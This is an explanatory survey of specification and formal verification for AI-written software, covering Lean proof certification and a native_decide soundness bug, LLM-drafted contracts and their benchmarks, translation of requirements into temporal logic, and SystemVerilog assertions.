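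The statement to be proved about software is rarely both short and widely read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. For xv6, the trusted specifications and processor model total 25,839 lines. At an assumed speed of 100 lines an hour, one person would need six and a half working weeks to read 26,000 lines, and more than 30 years to read the 6.5 million lines of proof.

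### Tools that list axioms and compare statements

Tools can check whether a proof establishes exactly the statement that people approved, with no term redefined. The certification of Alpöge's proof shows how.

KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that nine days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions for AI-made Lean proofs: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the day after the release.

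For the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools found that it exactly matched what Alpöge had proved. One was Comparator, which Lean launched in June 2026 and describes as a sandboxed judge. Sutherland also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files the proof depends on were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition in the library.

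For the fourth question, the volunteers exported the proof to a plain data file, because Lean source code can run programs while it compiles. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the file. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that, if set theory is consistent, they cannot accept a false theorem. Sutherland's fastest run took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron had returned no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof, and Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection.

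Lean listed only three axioms for Alpöge's proof, all of them standard. A fourth axiom would have been a warning, as a bug reported by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026 illustrates. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of the theorem only a few lines long.

The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. Lean has two versions of this function. Proofs use a logical definition, while the compiled code runs faster. If someone asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the definition returned an empty text but the compiled code returned the whole original text. The fake proof evaluated the same expression both ways and concluded that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

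The fake proof used native_decide, a feature that runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom. The proof checker worked correctly, but the axiom it was given was false. An independent checker would have accepted the same steps unless it was configured to reject unfamiliar axioms, so a second checker alone would not have helped. Reading the proof's list of axioms would have revealed the one that native_decide added. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

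Alpöge's proof used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions affected by the bug, but the proof depends only on the three standard axioms, so the bug could not have helped it.

Verified programs do not have the same protection, because people run the compiled code, not the logical definition. A valid Lean proof could show, using only standard axioms, that a program's text is empty, and the program could still produce the whole text when it runs. The trusted base therefore includes the compiler and runtime, which do not appear in the list of axioms.

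### A proposal to review only specifications

In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (November 2026), Hickey proposes that engineers stop reading code. AI agents would write the code and the proofs, and people would review only the specifications at the boundaries between modules. Before a person sees a change, software would check that the proof uses no unproved axioms, that some input satisfies the preconditions, and that the proof fails when someone deliberately adds bugs to the code. Specifications could also limit running time and memory, which would address omissions like the one in Verdi.

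Hickey estimates that this would cut the attention people spend on review by more than 90%, but nobody has measured the saving yet. The first planned measurement will compare lines of specification with lines of code and proof, which Hickey acknowledges is only a proxy for attention. Having agents verify their code raised the cost of producing it by a factor of up to 2.9 on five small Rust systems, though the test used one model and three runs per condition.

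The saving depends on two numbers. Let r be the length of the specification divided by the length of the code, and let c be how many times longer a line of specification takes to read than a line of code. Then

saving = 1 − c × r.

Hickey's example is a 25-line specification for 5,000 lines of code, so r is 0.005. Even if a line of specification took 20 times as long to read as a line of code, reading the specification instead of the code would save 90% of the time. The ratio is much higher for the kernels. seL4's abstract specification is 56% as long as its C code. For xv6, the definitions behind the console theorem, excluding the processor model, are about 70% as long as the kernel. If a line of specification took as long to read as a line of code, the savings would be 44% for seL4 and about 30% for xv6. If it took twice as long, reading either specification would take longer than reading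 the code.

These figures are for reading a whole system once. Hickey is mainly concerned with reviewing changes, and no one would need to read a change that does not alter the specification. Over many changes, the saving could come much closer to the estimate, even for a kernel.

The automatic checks cover some classes of error better than others. Requiring an input that satisfies the preconditions exposes contradictory ones, but xv6's vacuous crash-safety theorem would have passed this check because freshly made disks satisfy its preconditions. None of the checks compares an assumption about the network or disk with how the real one behaves. Reviewers would see such an assumption only if it appeared in a module's specification, and that specification was wrong for most of the bugs in the code connecting Verdi and Chapar to their networks and disks.

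## Language models that draft program specifications from prose

Under Hickey's proposal, people would still review specifications but would not have to write them. A language model can turn a sentence or document in ordinary language into conditions a tool can check. A contract derived from code may record the code's bugs. Drafting it from prose avoids this, but prose is often ambiguous.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. The request could reasonably mean keeping one copy of each number, which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 4]. A model asked for code typically writes the first version. A user who wanted the second may not notice, because the code looks right and runs without errors.

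### From test cases to whole languages

Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, arranges specifications in a range from partial to complete. For the second reading of the request, the first three kinds would look like this:

- A test case gives the expected output for one input: [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4].
- A code contract is a condition in ordinary code, which the program checks as it runs. One such condition is that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
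- A logical contract puts such conditions in a language like Dafny or Verus, where a verifier can check them for all inputs before the program runs.

Domain-specific languages are at the far end. Each is a notation for one kind of program, such as parsers for network messages, and a description written in it is detailed enough for a tool to generate the code.

A single test can distinguish the two readings, but it doesn't specify the result for any other input. Lahiri's code contract for the second reading asserts that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This excludes [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. But it accepts [1, 1, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 1], because neither assertion restricts the order of the result or how often a number appears in it. The user probably wants neither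 list, so choosing the right reading is not enough, even for a one-line request.

### Scoring a specification against tests

Nobody can compare a specification directly with an intention, so researchers compare it with examples. Let T be a set of tests, each pairing an input i with a correct output o. By Lahiri's definitions, a specification is sound for T if it holds on every pair in T. It is complete for T if it fails whenever the correct output o is replaced by an altered output o′. Some inputs have several acceptable outputs, so the usual measure of completeness is a fraction:

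completeness = altered pairs (i, o′) that the specification rejects ÷ all altered pairs.

Both measures work before anyone has written the program.

Lahiri applies them to a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the common elements of two arrays, a and b. Expert reviewers had labelled the contract "strong". It has two postconditions:

- If x is in the result, then x is in both a and b.
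- No element appears twice in the result.

If a is [1, 2, 3] and b is [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. The table shows the results of checking four altered versions of this output against the original contract and a corrected one. The corrected contract replaces "if … then" in the first postcondition with "if and only if".

| Output | Original contract | Corrected contract |
|---|---|---|
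| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |

Both contracts are sound on this test. The original rejects two of the four altered outputs, so its completeness is 50%, while the corrected one scores 100%. The empty list satisfies the original contract because the condition "x is in the result" never holds, so a function that always returns an empty list would meet it for any two arrays.

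The percentage depends on which alterations the tester picks. The original contract would have scored 100% if every alteration had added an element, and zero if every alteration had removed one. Lahiri therefore wants alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make. Even the corrected contract accepts [3, 2], which is a flaw only if the user cares about the order. Still, in the full evaluation the measures exposed three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent.

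A specification can also score well on outputs despite having a bad precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification by hand that accepted every correct output in its tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input the function was supposed to handle. As in the example of the largest-number function with an impossible precondition, code could do anything on those inputs and still satisfy the specification. They propose a separate score for the share of required inputs that the precondition accepts, which is zero in this case. They did not measure how often models make this mistake.

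### Real bugs and network formats

Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Endres, Fakhoury, Lahiri and colleagues had language models write postconditions from descriptions in ordinary language. They tested the postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Lahiri reports that the postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon had missed. A postcondition that merely described the buggy code would not have caught the bug, so at least some of the drafts expressed what the code was meant to do. The models tested are now several generations old.

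3DGen, which Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues published in 2025, is at the other end of Lahiri's range. Its AI agents translate the prose of an internet standard into 3D, a language for describing binary message formats. The agents use automatically generated tests to find errors in their drafts. The EverParse compiler then turns the finished description into a parser in C or Rust, with a proof that the parser is memory-safe and follows the description. The system has produced verified parsers for 20 formats, including those of DNS, which looks up internet addresses, and QUIC, which carries web traffic.

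The proof covers only the step from the 3D description to the parser. If the agents gave a field 8 bits where the standard gives it 16, EverParse would produce a verified parser for the wrong format unless a test exposed the error. Network standards are also a favourable test case, because committees write them so that independent teams can build compatible software.

Full contracts for general programs have been harder to draft. In *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, a 2025 survey that mostly covers older models, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan found that models succeeded more often with short assertions about one piece of code or one signal than with full contracts.

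### Scores on VERINA and CLEVER

Two Lean benchmarks include the task of writing a full contract from prose. *Verina* has 189 tasks, with a median description of 110 words and a median reference specification of 4 lines. Its grader first tries to prove that the model's specification agrees with the reference. If that fails, it uses tests, typically five correct outputs and a dozen cases that the specification should reject. (*Verina* uses "sound" and "complete" in the opposite senses from Lahiri.) In 2025, OpenAI's o3 got 52.3% of the specifications right in one attempt.

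The best score so far is 86.6%, which Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, achieved with Claude Opus 4.5 and a procedure called VeriSpecGen. Opus alone scored 59.0% in one attempt. VeriSpecGen works in four steps:

1. A model splits the description into small requirements. For "find the most frequent element", these are that the list is not empty, that no other element occurs more often than the result, and a rule for ties.
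2. It writes tests for each requirement, including invalid inputs and wrong outputs, and records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. It drafts the specification and checks it against the tests. In the list [1, 2] both numbers occur once, so if the draft accepts the wrong one, the record points to the rule for ties and the model repairs that clause.
4. Once every test passes, the model writes new tests designed to break the specification.

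When Opus reviewed and revised its own drafts without tests, it reached only 72.2%. For a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the same self-review lowered the score from 29.3% to 27.0%. However, a language model also wrote the program that produces the tests' expected outputs, so the tests will not reveal a misreading of the description that the program and the specification share.

A more recent run shows how unreliable specification scores can be. In September 2026, Nair and colleagues tried GPT-5.6 on the same tasks with four setups. The grader recorded 469 failures, but 357 involved errors in the grading software, and the other 112 lacked enough evidence to show that the specification was wrong. One task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. According to the grader, the model's specification accepted none of the five correct outputs and rejected none of the 15 wrong ones.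 The specification actually described the intended result, but Lean could not evaluate it on the tests.

*CLEVER* (2025) has 161 tasks and a stricter requirement that the model prove its specification equivalent to a hidden reference specification. The first systems succeeded on at most three tasks. *CLEVER Leaderboard* lists a best result of one task for the whole process, which also includes writing the code and proving it correct.

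*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Claude did best, with 67 specifications proved equivalent over several runs. But the paper also found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Claude matched the reference on 65 of the 80 tasks where it was sound.

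Claude succeeded on 159 of the 161 tasks by a looser standard, which requires a specification to be a defensible reading of the description. This figure is weaker evidence because it relies on the agents' own judgement, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

In 13 tasks the reference was sound but no agent-written specification matched it, because the description allowed more than one reading, as the request to remove duplicates does. The researchers asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 tasks it had not matched with its improved prompt. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them, covering 11 tasks, matched a reference. Writing more drafts therefore did little to recover the reading the reference's author intended.

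### Missing conditions

People and models tend to make different mistakes. Of the 80 faulty references in CLEVER, 48 contained slips in writing Lean, such as misplaced parentheses. Nair and colleagues examine one such reference, for the area of a triangle with side a and height h. Its author evidently meant two rules, one for a = 0 and one for every other a. Without a pair of parentheses, Lean parses the second rule as part of the first, so the reference requires nothing when a is not zero. For a side of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999. GPT-5.6's specification correctly required ah/2, so it could not be equivalent to the reference.

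Almost all of Claude's mistakes were about meaning, and Sosso and colleagues report that most were missing constraints. Claude wrote few faulty specifications, with ten in the first run and two after the researchers improved the instructions.

Expert reviewers also overlook missing constraints. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems for Verus. A coding agent drafted most of its reference specifications, and people reviewed them. The researchers then turned the postconditions into runnable checks, tried them on wrong outputs, and found that 60 were incomplete. One was for a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative.

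Agents also leave out whole theorems. In *VeriBench*, three coding agents translated Python programs into Lean and wrote theorems that the programs should satisfy. None scored above 0.11 out of 1 for how well its theorems covered the reference theorems. The agents started from code, so this is only indirect evidence about drafting specifications from prose.

Results are more mixed in *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), which has 581 tasks from the programming site Codeforces. The tests include inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs. A specification passes only if it accepts all valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects all invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

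| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

The drop between the columns comes from specifications whose only fault was accepting too much. These make up almost half of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures but only about a fifth of Gemini's. The other failures include specifications that rejected something valid and some that did not compile. The agents could check their drafts against three sample tests, but a specification should accept all three, so the tests can reveal a condition that is too strict but not one that is missing.

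Failure to understand the problem explains only part of this. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write correct Python solutions to 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. The model also judged its own work unreliably, approving 49 of 191 specifications that compiled but failed a test.

Missing conditions are the most common error in several of these studies, though not for every model. They are also the more dangerous kind, because a proof can succeed despite them.

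### Specification scores beside proof scores

Whether models are better at specifications or proofs depends mainly on how many attempts they get. On *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for 57.2% of problems in one attempt, but proved the supplied code correct for only 13.8%. On a subset of 200 problems, its proof score rose to 48.5% when it could repair its work up to ten times using the verifier's error messages.

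| Benchmark and system | Conditions | Specifications | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verina*, o3 | One attempt | 52% | 5% |
| *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 | One attempt | 57% | 14% |
| *Verina*, best result for each task | Repeated attempts with feedback | 87% | 97% |
| *CLEVER*, Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent with tools, sound references | 81% | 90% |

Models score higher on specifications than on proofs when they have one attempt, and higher on proofs once they can work with feedback. The scores within each of the last two rows are not directly comparable. In the *Verina* row, the 97% is Aristotle's score, which counts refutations as well as proofs, and this favours the proof side. In the *CLEVER* row, Claude's 81% combines several runs while its 90% comes from one, which favours the specification side. Proofs probably do lead, but these figures can't establish by how much.

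The reversal is probably due to the quality of the feedback. A proof checker rejects every wrong proof and shows where it failed, so further attempts tend to help. A model revising a specification has only tests for feedback, and these may be based on the same misunderstanding as the specification.

Proof scores can also rise higher than specification scores. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a set of formal proofs in mathematics, four systems had reached 100% by 29 October. A specification benchmark that accepts only one reading per task can mark even a perfect drafter wrong when the prose allows more than one, as it does for 13 descriptions in *CLEVER*.

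## Translating written requirements into temporal logic

The contracts in *Verina* and *CLEVER* describe functions that take an input and return a result. A lift controller or a network protocol never returns, so its requirements concern what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order. Engineers usually write these requirements in prose, but a model checker needs them in temporal logic.

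The most common kind is linear temporal logic (LTL). It describes a trace, which is an endless sequence of states, and in each state a basic statement such as "the door is open" is either true or false. LTL has four main operators for time:

- G p ("always"): p is true now and in every later state.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or in some later state.
- X p ("next"): p is true in the next state.
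- p U q ("until"): q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that.

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact rule for "until". At position i, p U q holds if q is true at some position k ≥ i and p is true at every position from i to k − 1. So q must eventually be true, and p may already be false at that point. A variant called weak until, p W q, also holds if q is never true, as long as p stays true forever. It is short for (p U q) ∨ G p.

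### One sentence, five formulas

Take the requirement "when a request is raised it stays up until it is granted". Let r mean that the request is up and g that a grant is given. The sentence has at least five plausible translations:

| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | G(r → (r U g)) | A request stays up until a grant, and the grant must come |
| Weak | G(r → (r W g)) | A request stays up until a grant, or forever if none comes |
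| Start only | r → (r U g) | The rule applies only to a request that is up in the very first state |
| Rising edge | G((¬r ∧ X r) → X(r U g)) | The rule applies only from the moment a request goes up |
| Overlap | G(r → (r U (r ∧ g))) | The request must still be up when the grant arrives |

Four short traces distinguish them. A dash marks a state where neither r nor g is true, and the last state shown repeats forever.

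| Trace | Strong | Weak | Start only | Rising edge | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| –, r, r, … (the grant never comes) | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| –, r, –, … (the request drops without a grant) | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| –, r, r and g, r, –, … (the request lingers after the grant) | Fails | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| –, r, g, –, … (the request drops as the grant arrives) | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

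Any two columns differ in at least one row, so no two formulas are equivalent. In the lingering trace, for example, the leftover r counts as a new request under Strong, and that request is never granted. Under Rising edge it does not count, because the signal did not go up again.

The right formula depends on the system and can't be determined from the sentence alone. If the requirement is for the device that makes the request, Weak is probably the better choice, because the device can keep its signal up but cannot force a grant. A separate requirement, for the component that issues grants, would then state that a grant eventually comes.

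### Catalogues of recurring patterns

In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett proposed in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* that most people need only a few kinds of formula and could copy them from a catalogue. The user chooses a pattern, such as "response" (P is always followed by S), and a scope, the part of the run where the pattern applies. For response over the whole run, the catalogue supplies the template G(P → F S), and the user fills in P and S.

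"Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification" surveyed 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92% matched one of its patterns, which are templates for common kinds of requirements. Response (one event must lead to another), "always" and "never" accounted for 80%. Templates help most with the rarer, complicated requirements. For example, the rule that a lift, once called to a floor, may arrive there at most twice before it opens its doors takes five nested "untils" in linear temporal logic (LTL).

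The catalogue cannot tell users which entry they need. The request requirement fits at least three:

- A response in which nothing forbidden may happen between P and S gives Strong, if the forbidden event is the request dropping. The survey found 41 specifications of this kind.
- "Always", with the scope "after the request until the grant", gives Weak.
- "Always", with the scope "between the request and the grant", gives a sixth reading. If the grant never comes, there is no "between", so the request may drop at any time.

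This difference is hard to infer from the names of the two scopes. A rising edge is a change in a signal rather than its value, so expressing it requires an addition to the catalogue. *Events in Property Patterns* extends the patterns to cover such changes.

About ten of the collected specifications were clearly wrong, because the formula either did not match its description or made no sense. Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns would make specifications more likely to be correct, but acknowledged that they would need experiments with people to show this.

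### Restricted English

FRET, an open-source tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English called FRETISH. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists its fields as scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. For the request requirement, the condition would be that the request goes up, the component would be the requesting device, the timing would be "until the grant", and the response would be that the request is up.

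FRET translates the completed sentence into temporal logic by fixed rules, so the same sentence always produces the same formula. It can also produce input for model checkers and monitors that watch a running system. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reports that FRETISH helped formal-methods specialists and requirements engineers work together without a steep learning curve for either.

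A fixed meaning makes the sentence unambiguous, but the writer may still have a different one in mind. FRET's rules determine whether the grant is required, and an engineer who assumes the opposite gets a precise formula for the wrong requirement. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how FRET therefore explains each requirement in words and diagrams and includes a simulator. The original prose goes into a comments field, and a person has to judge whether the restricted sentence matches it.

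FRET can also check whether any system could meet a set of requirements. This check can reveal a conflict, but it cannot detect that a consistent set describes the wrong behaviour. Users can also link a general requirement to the detailed ones beneath it. *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022) explains that these links help people trace requirements but have no logical meaning, so the detailed requirements could all hold while the general one fails.

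None of this helps with a requirement that nobody thought to write down. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which draws on four case studies, describes knowing which properties to specify as one of the biggest bottlenecks in formal methods.

### Language models

Language models accept ordinary sentences. According to *NeuroSTAR* (2026), early machine-learning tools only sorted sentences into Dwyer's patterns. Researchers then trained small language models on pairs of sentences and formulas, and more recently turned to large general-purpose models.

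*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) had a model return the whole formula along with a list of sentence fragments and their translations. One pair matches "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1), for two grants g0 and g1. If a pair is wrong, the user corrects it and the model rewrites the formula. For the request requirement, a user could change the translation of "until it is granted" from r U g to r W g without changing the rest.

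Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for a model. Before any human correction, the tool translated 44% of them correctly using Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022. Cosler and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if it matched the meaning the expert intended, even if the sentence allowed another.

Correct fragments can still combine into a wrong formula. The tool's own instructions to the model pair a sentence very similar to the request requirement, "Globally if a holds then c is true until b", with the formula G a → c U b. Each fragment is right, but the formula has no parentheses, so by the usual rules G applies only to a. The formula therefore requires c U b only if a holds forever. With r in place of a and c, and g in place of b, a request could drop without a grant and the formula would still be satisfied.

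Later tools add steps to the translation. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) has the model break a requirement into an intermediate form before LTL is produced, and *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small models with symbolic checks.

### How the test changes the score

Published accuracy varies widely, partly because researchers use different tests.

Exact match compares the text of a formula with a reference, so it can reject a correct answer. Cosler and colleagues give "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as an example of an ambiguous sentence, because it could mean (a U b) ∨ G a or a U (b ∨ G a). Both formulas are equivalent to a W b, but exact match would reject one if the reference were the other.

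A test for logical equivalence accepts both. A tool checks that no trace satisfies one formula and violates the other. This is the fairest automatic test if the reference formula is right, but it still rejects a formula based on a different, reasonable reading of the requirement.

Agreement on traces is more lenient. The tester supplies some traces that should satisfy the formula and some that should not. Strong, Weak and Rising edge all pass if the good trace is the one where the request drops as the grant arrives and the bad trace is the one where the request drops without a grant.

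Many benchmarks replace the basic statements with placeholders. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) trained its translator this way so that it would work in any field. "You have an apple until you eat it" becomes "prop1 until prop2", so the model translates only the time structure. *GinSign* (2025) therefore reports two scores, one for the structure alone and one that also requires the basic statements to be correct.

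The table shows how much these choices matter. Bayat, Quansah and Newcomb stand for studies described below.

| Study | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues, placeholders | NL2TL | Equivalence | 100% |
| English and colleagues, real names | NL2TL, with a GPT model choosing the names | Two traces | 46–61% |
| Bayat, placeholders | Claude Opus 4.7 | Equivalence | 69% |
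| Bayat, robot instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | Equivalence | 48% |
| Quansah, 13 technical fields | NeuroNL2LTL | Equivalence | 28% |
| Newcomb, real requirements | GPT 5.2 | Human judgement | 83% |

The 100% is less impressive because the benchmark uses only 43 sentence templates. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), Bayat, Ozay and colleagues gave the requirements from that benchmark to Claude Opus 4.7, which got at most 76% right. Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible readings, since 36 of the 43 templates come from the nl2spec experts' deliberately difficult sentences.

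Bayat and colleagues built a more varied benchmark. They generated 897 random formulas, turned them into English by fixed rules, and had language models paraphrase the result. Translation accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the English mattered much less. The team also examined the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases. This raised the average score by 9 to 11 percentage points, so many of the apparent translation errors were due to mistakes in the English.

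Random formulas can be far more complex than anything an engineer would write. Most of the specifications Dwyer and colleagues collected were simple, so models probably do better than 69% on everyday requirements.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real documents and judged the formulas by hand. The models were right on 63% to 83% of first attempts. GPT 5.2 scored highest, although pairs of its formulas for the same requirement had the same structure only 37% of the time. Many of the differences were only in form, but an exact-match test would have counted them as errors.

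Two requirements that look easy caused the most trouble. One allows a manual override except under two conditions, and models got it right only 17% of the time. A typical formula required the override to be available when neither condition applied but didn't prohibit it otherwise, so a system that always allowed the override would satisfy the formula. The other requirement allows only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else may only listen. Models often covered the speaker or the listeners, but not both. As with the program contracts that models draft, leaving out a condition produces a formula that looks right but accepts systems that violate the requirement.

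### Wrong signal or wrong timing

A translation can go wrong in two ways. In a grounding error, the formula refers to the wrong part of the system. For example, "the door is closed" might refer to the signal that tells the door to close or to the sensor that confirms it has closed. In a timing error, the formula uses the right signals but has the wrong operators or puts them in the wrong place.

English and colleagues measured grounding, the matching of phrases to the names used in formulas, in three simulated settings. In the warehouse setting, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock). Even when the GPT models received the full list of names, they matched every phrase in a sentence correctly at most 13% of the time. With examples instead of the list, the figure was at most 8%, yet 46% of the resulting formulas gave the right answer on both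 sample traces. Agreement on two traces is therefore weak evidence that a formula refers to the right things. These models were small and dated from 2025 or earlier, but Claude Opus 4.7 also had difficulty with grounding. Its score fell from about 68% with placeholders to 48% when it had to interpret instructions for a robot.

Most of the errors analyzed in *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) were about timing. The system receives a definition of each basic statement along with the requirement, which makes grounding easier. Its output was well formed 94% of the time but equivalent to the reference formula only 28% of the time. The system rejects formulas that no trace satisfies and formulas that every trace satisfies, but 72% of its errors passed both checks. In a sample of 100 such errors, 41 put operators in the wrong place, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 confused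 "until" with a related operator such as weak until. Only 26 involved the basic statements or their meaning.

For comparison, Quansah and Bonnah tested general-purpose models from 2024, which scored at most 15%. The models failed mainly at grounding, often using names that were not in the definitions.

A domain expert has a reasonable chance of spotting a grounding error, because the wrong signal's name appears in the formula, but spotting a timing error requires knowing what the temporal operators mean.

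### Whether people can check the formula

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues tested how well people translate between English and linear temporal logic (LTL). The participants were students who had taken classes on LTL and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. When translating English into LTL, the researchers got 28% of their answers wrong, and the students in the later survey rounds got 47% wrong. In the other direction, the error rates were 15% for researchers and 23% to 24% for students.

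Reading was easier than writing, which favours having a model draft the formula and a person check it. But the formulas in the study were short, and people still misread about one in six or worse. Many of the mistakes match the differences between the five request formulas:

- Half of the students in one round, and 9 of 11 in another, read "until" as weak until. They would mistake Strong for Weak.
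- The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always", which turns Strong into Start only.
- Some people thought r U g requires r to become false when g arrives. They would wrongly reject a trace in which the request is still up at that moment.
- Some took "will turn on" to mean a change from off to on, the same interpretation that produces Rising edge. Greenman and colleagues considered this a reasonable reading of the English.

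Experts had some of these problems too. When asked to state that a red light is on in exactly one state, four researchers wrote formulas as if "eventually" referred to the first time the light comes on. One was F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which also allows the light to be on in earlier states.

Translating the formula back into English may not expose such mistakes. Bayat and colleagues' system shows users a fixed English version of each formula and asks them to confirm it. It renders p U q as "p holds until q holds", so its translation of Strong would nearly repeat the original requirement. A user who thinks a request may wait forever would have no reason to object.

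Concrete traces seem to work better. When Greenman and colleagues asked researchers whether a given trace satisfied a given formula, only 4 of 116 answers revealed a misconception. The questions differed from those in the translation tasks, so the error rates are not strictly comparable. A trace also helps only if it shows the case in dispute, but software can find such a trace when two candidate formulas are not equivalent. For Strong and Weak, it could show a request that stays up forever without a grant. Someone who knows the system could then say whether that is allowed, without knowing temporal logic.

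## Hardware assertions: a field where proof search was automated early

Chip designers check timing requirements like the request-and-grant rule with model checkers, which have searched for proofs automatically for decades. If automating proof search leaves specification as the main remaining work, chip design should have shown this first. The evidence from chip design supports the argument only in part. Engineers write the properties by hand, but they can also spend months getting a proof to finish, and in surveys, debugging takes more of their time than any other task.

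### One assertion, cycle by cycle

Most hardware teams that use assertions write them in SystemVerilog. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, put the share at about 80%. Take the requirement "a grant follows a request within one to three cycles", where a cycle is one tick of the circuit's clock:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
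    req |-> ##[1:3] gnt);
```

The first line makes the tool read the signals at each rising clock edge and skip the check during a reset. On the second line, "req" is the trigger and "##[1:3]" means "one to three cycles later". The operator "|->" starts the count in the cycle where the request is high. If that is cycle 0, the grant must be high in cycle 1, 2 or 3.

Another operator, "|=>", starts counting one cycle later. Changing that single character turns the requirement into two to four cycles:

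| The only grant comes | With "\|->" | With "\|=>" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle after the request | Holds | Fails |
| 2 or 3 cycles after | Holds | Holds |
| 4 cycles after | Fails | Holds |

Both versions compile. The wrong one rejects a circuit that grants after one cycle and accepts a circuit that takes four.

Even the right version allows many different behaviors. If requests arrive in cycles 0 and 1, a single grant in cycle 2 satisfies the assertion for both. A circuit that keeps its grant signal high forever also passes. If the circuit must answer each request separately, or must never grant without a request, the engineer must write more assertions.

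Engineers also write assumptions, which limit the inputs that the model checker considers. Without them, the model checker would report failures caused by inputs that the rest of the chip never sends to the circuit. But an assumption that also rules out inputs that do occur can hide real bugs.

### Properties that pass for an empty reason

The assertion above applies only when a request occurs, so it passes if no request ever does. Suppose an engineer assumes that requests never arrive while the circuit's "busy" signal is high, and a bug keeps that signal high from the start. The model checker then excludes every run that contains a request. Every assertion triggered by a request passes, and the bug goes undetected.

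*LASA*, a 2025 paper on chip security, gives the standard definition of this problem, calling a property vacuous in a design if the property holds and some part of it has no effect on the result. A tool can test for this by replacing part of the property and rerunning the check. Here it could replace the grant condition with one that is never true. The new assertion, "if there is a request, something impossible follows", can pass only if no request ever occurs.

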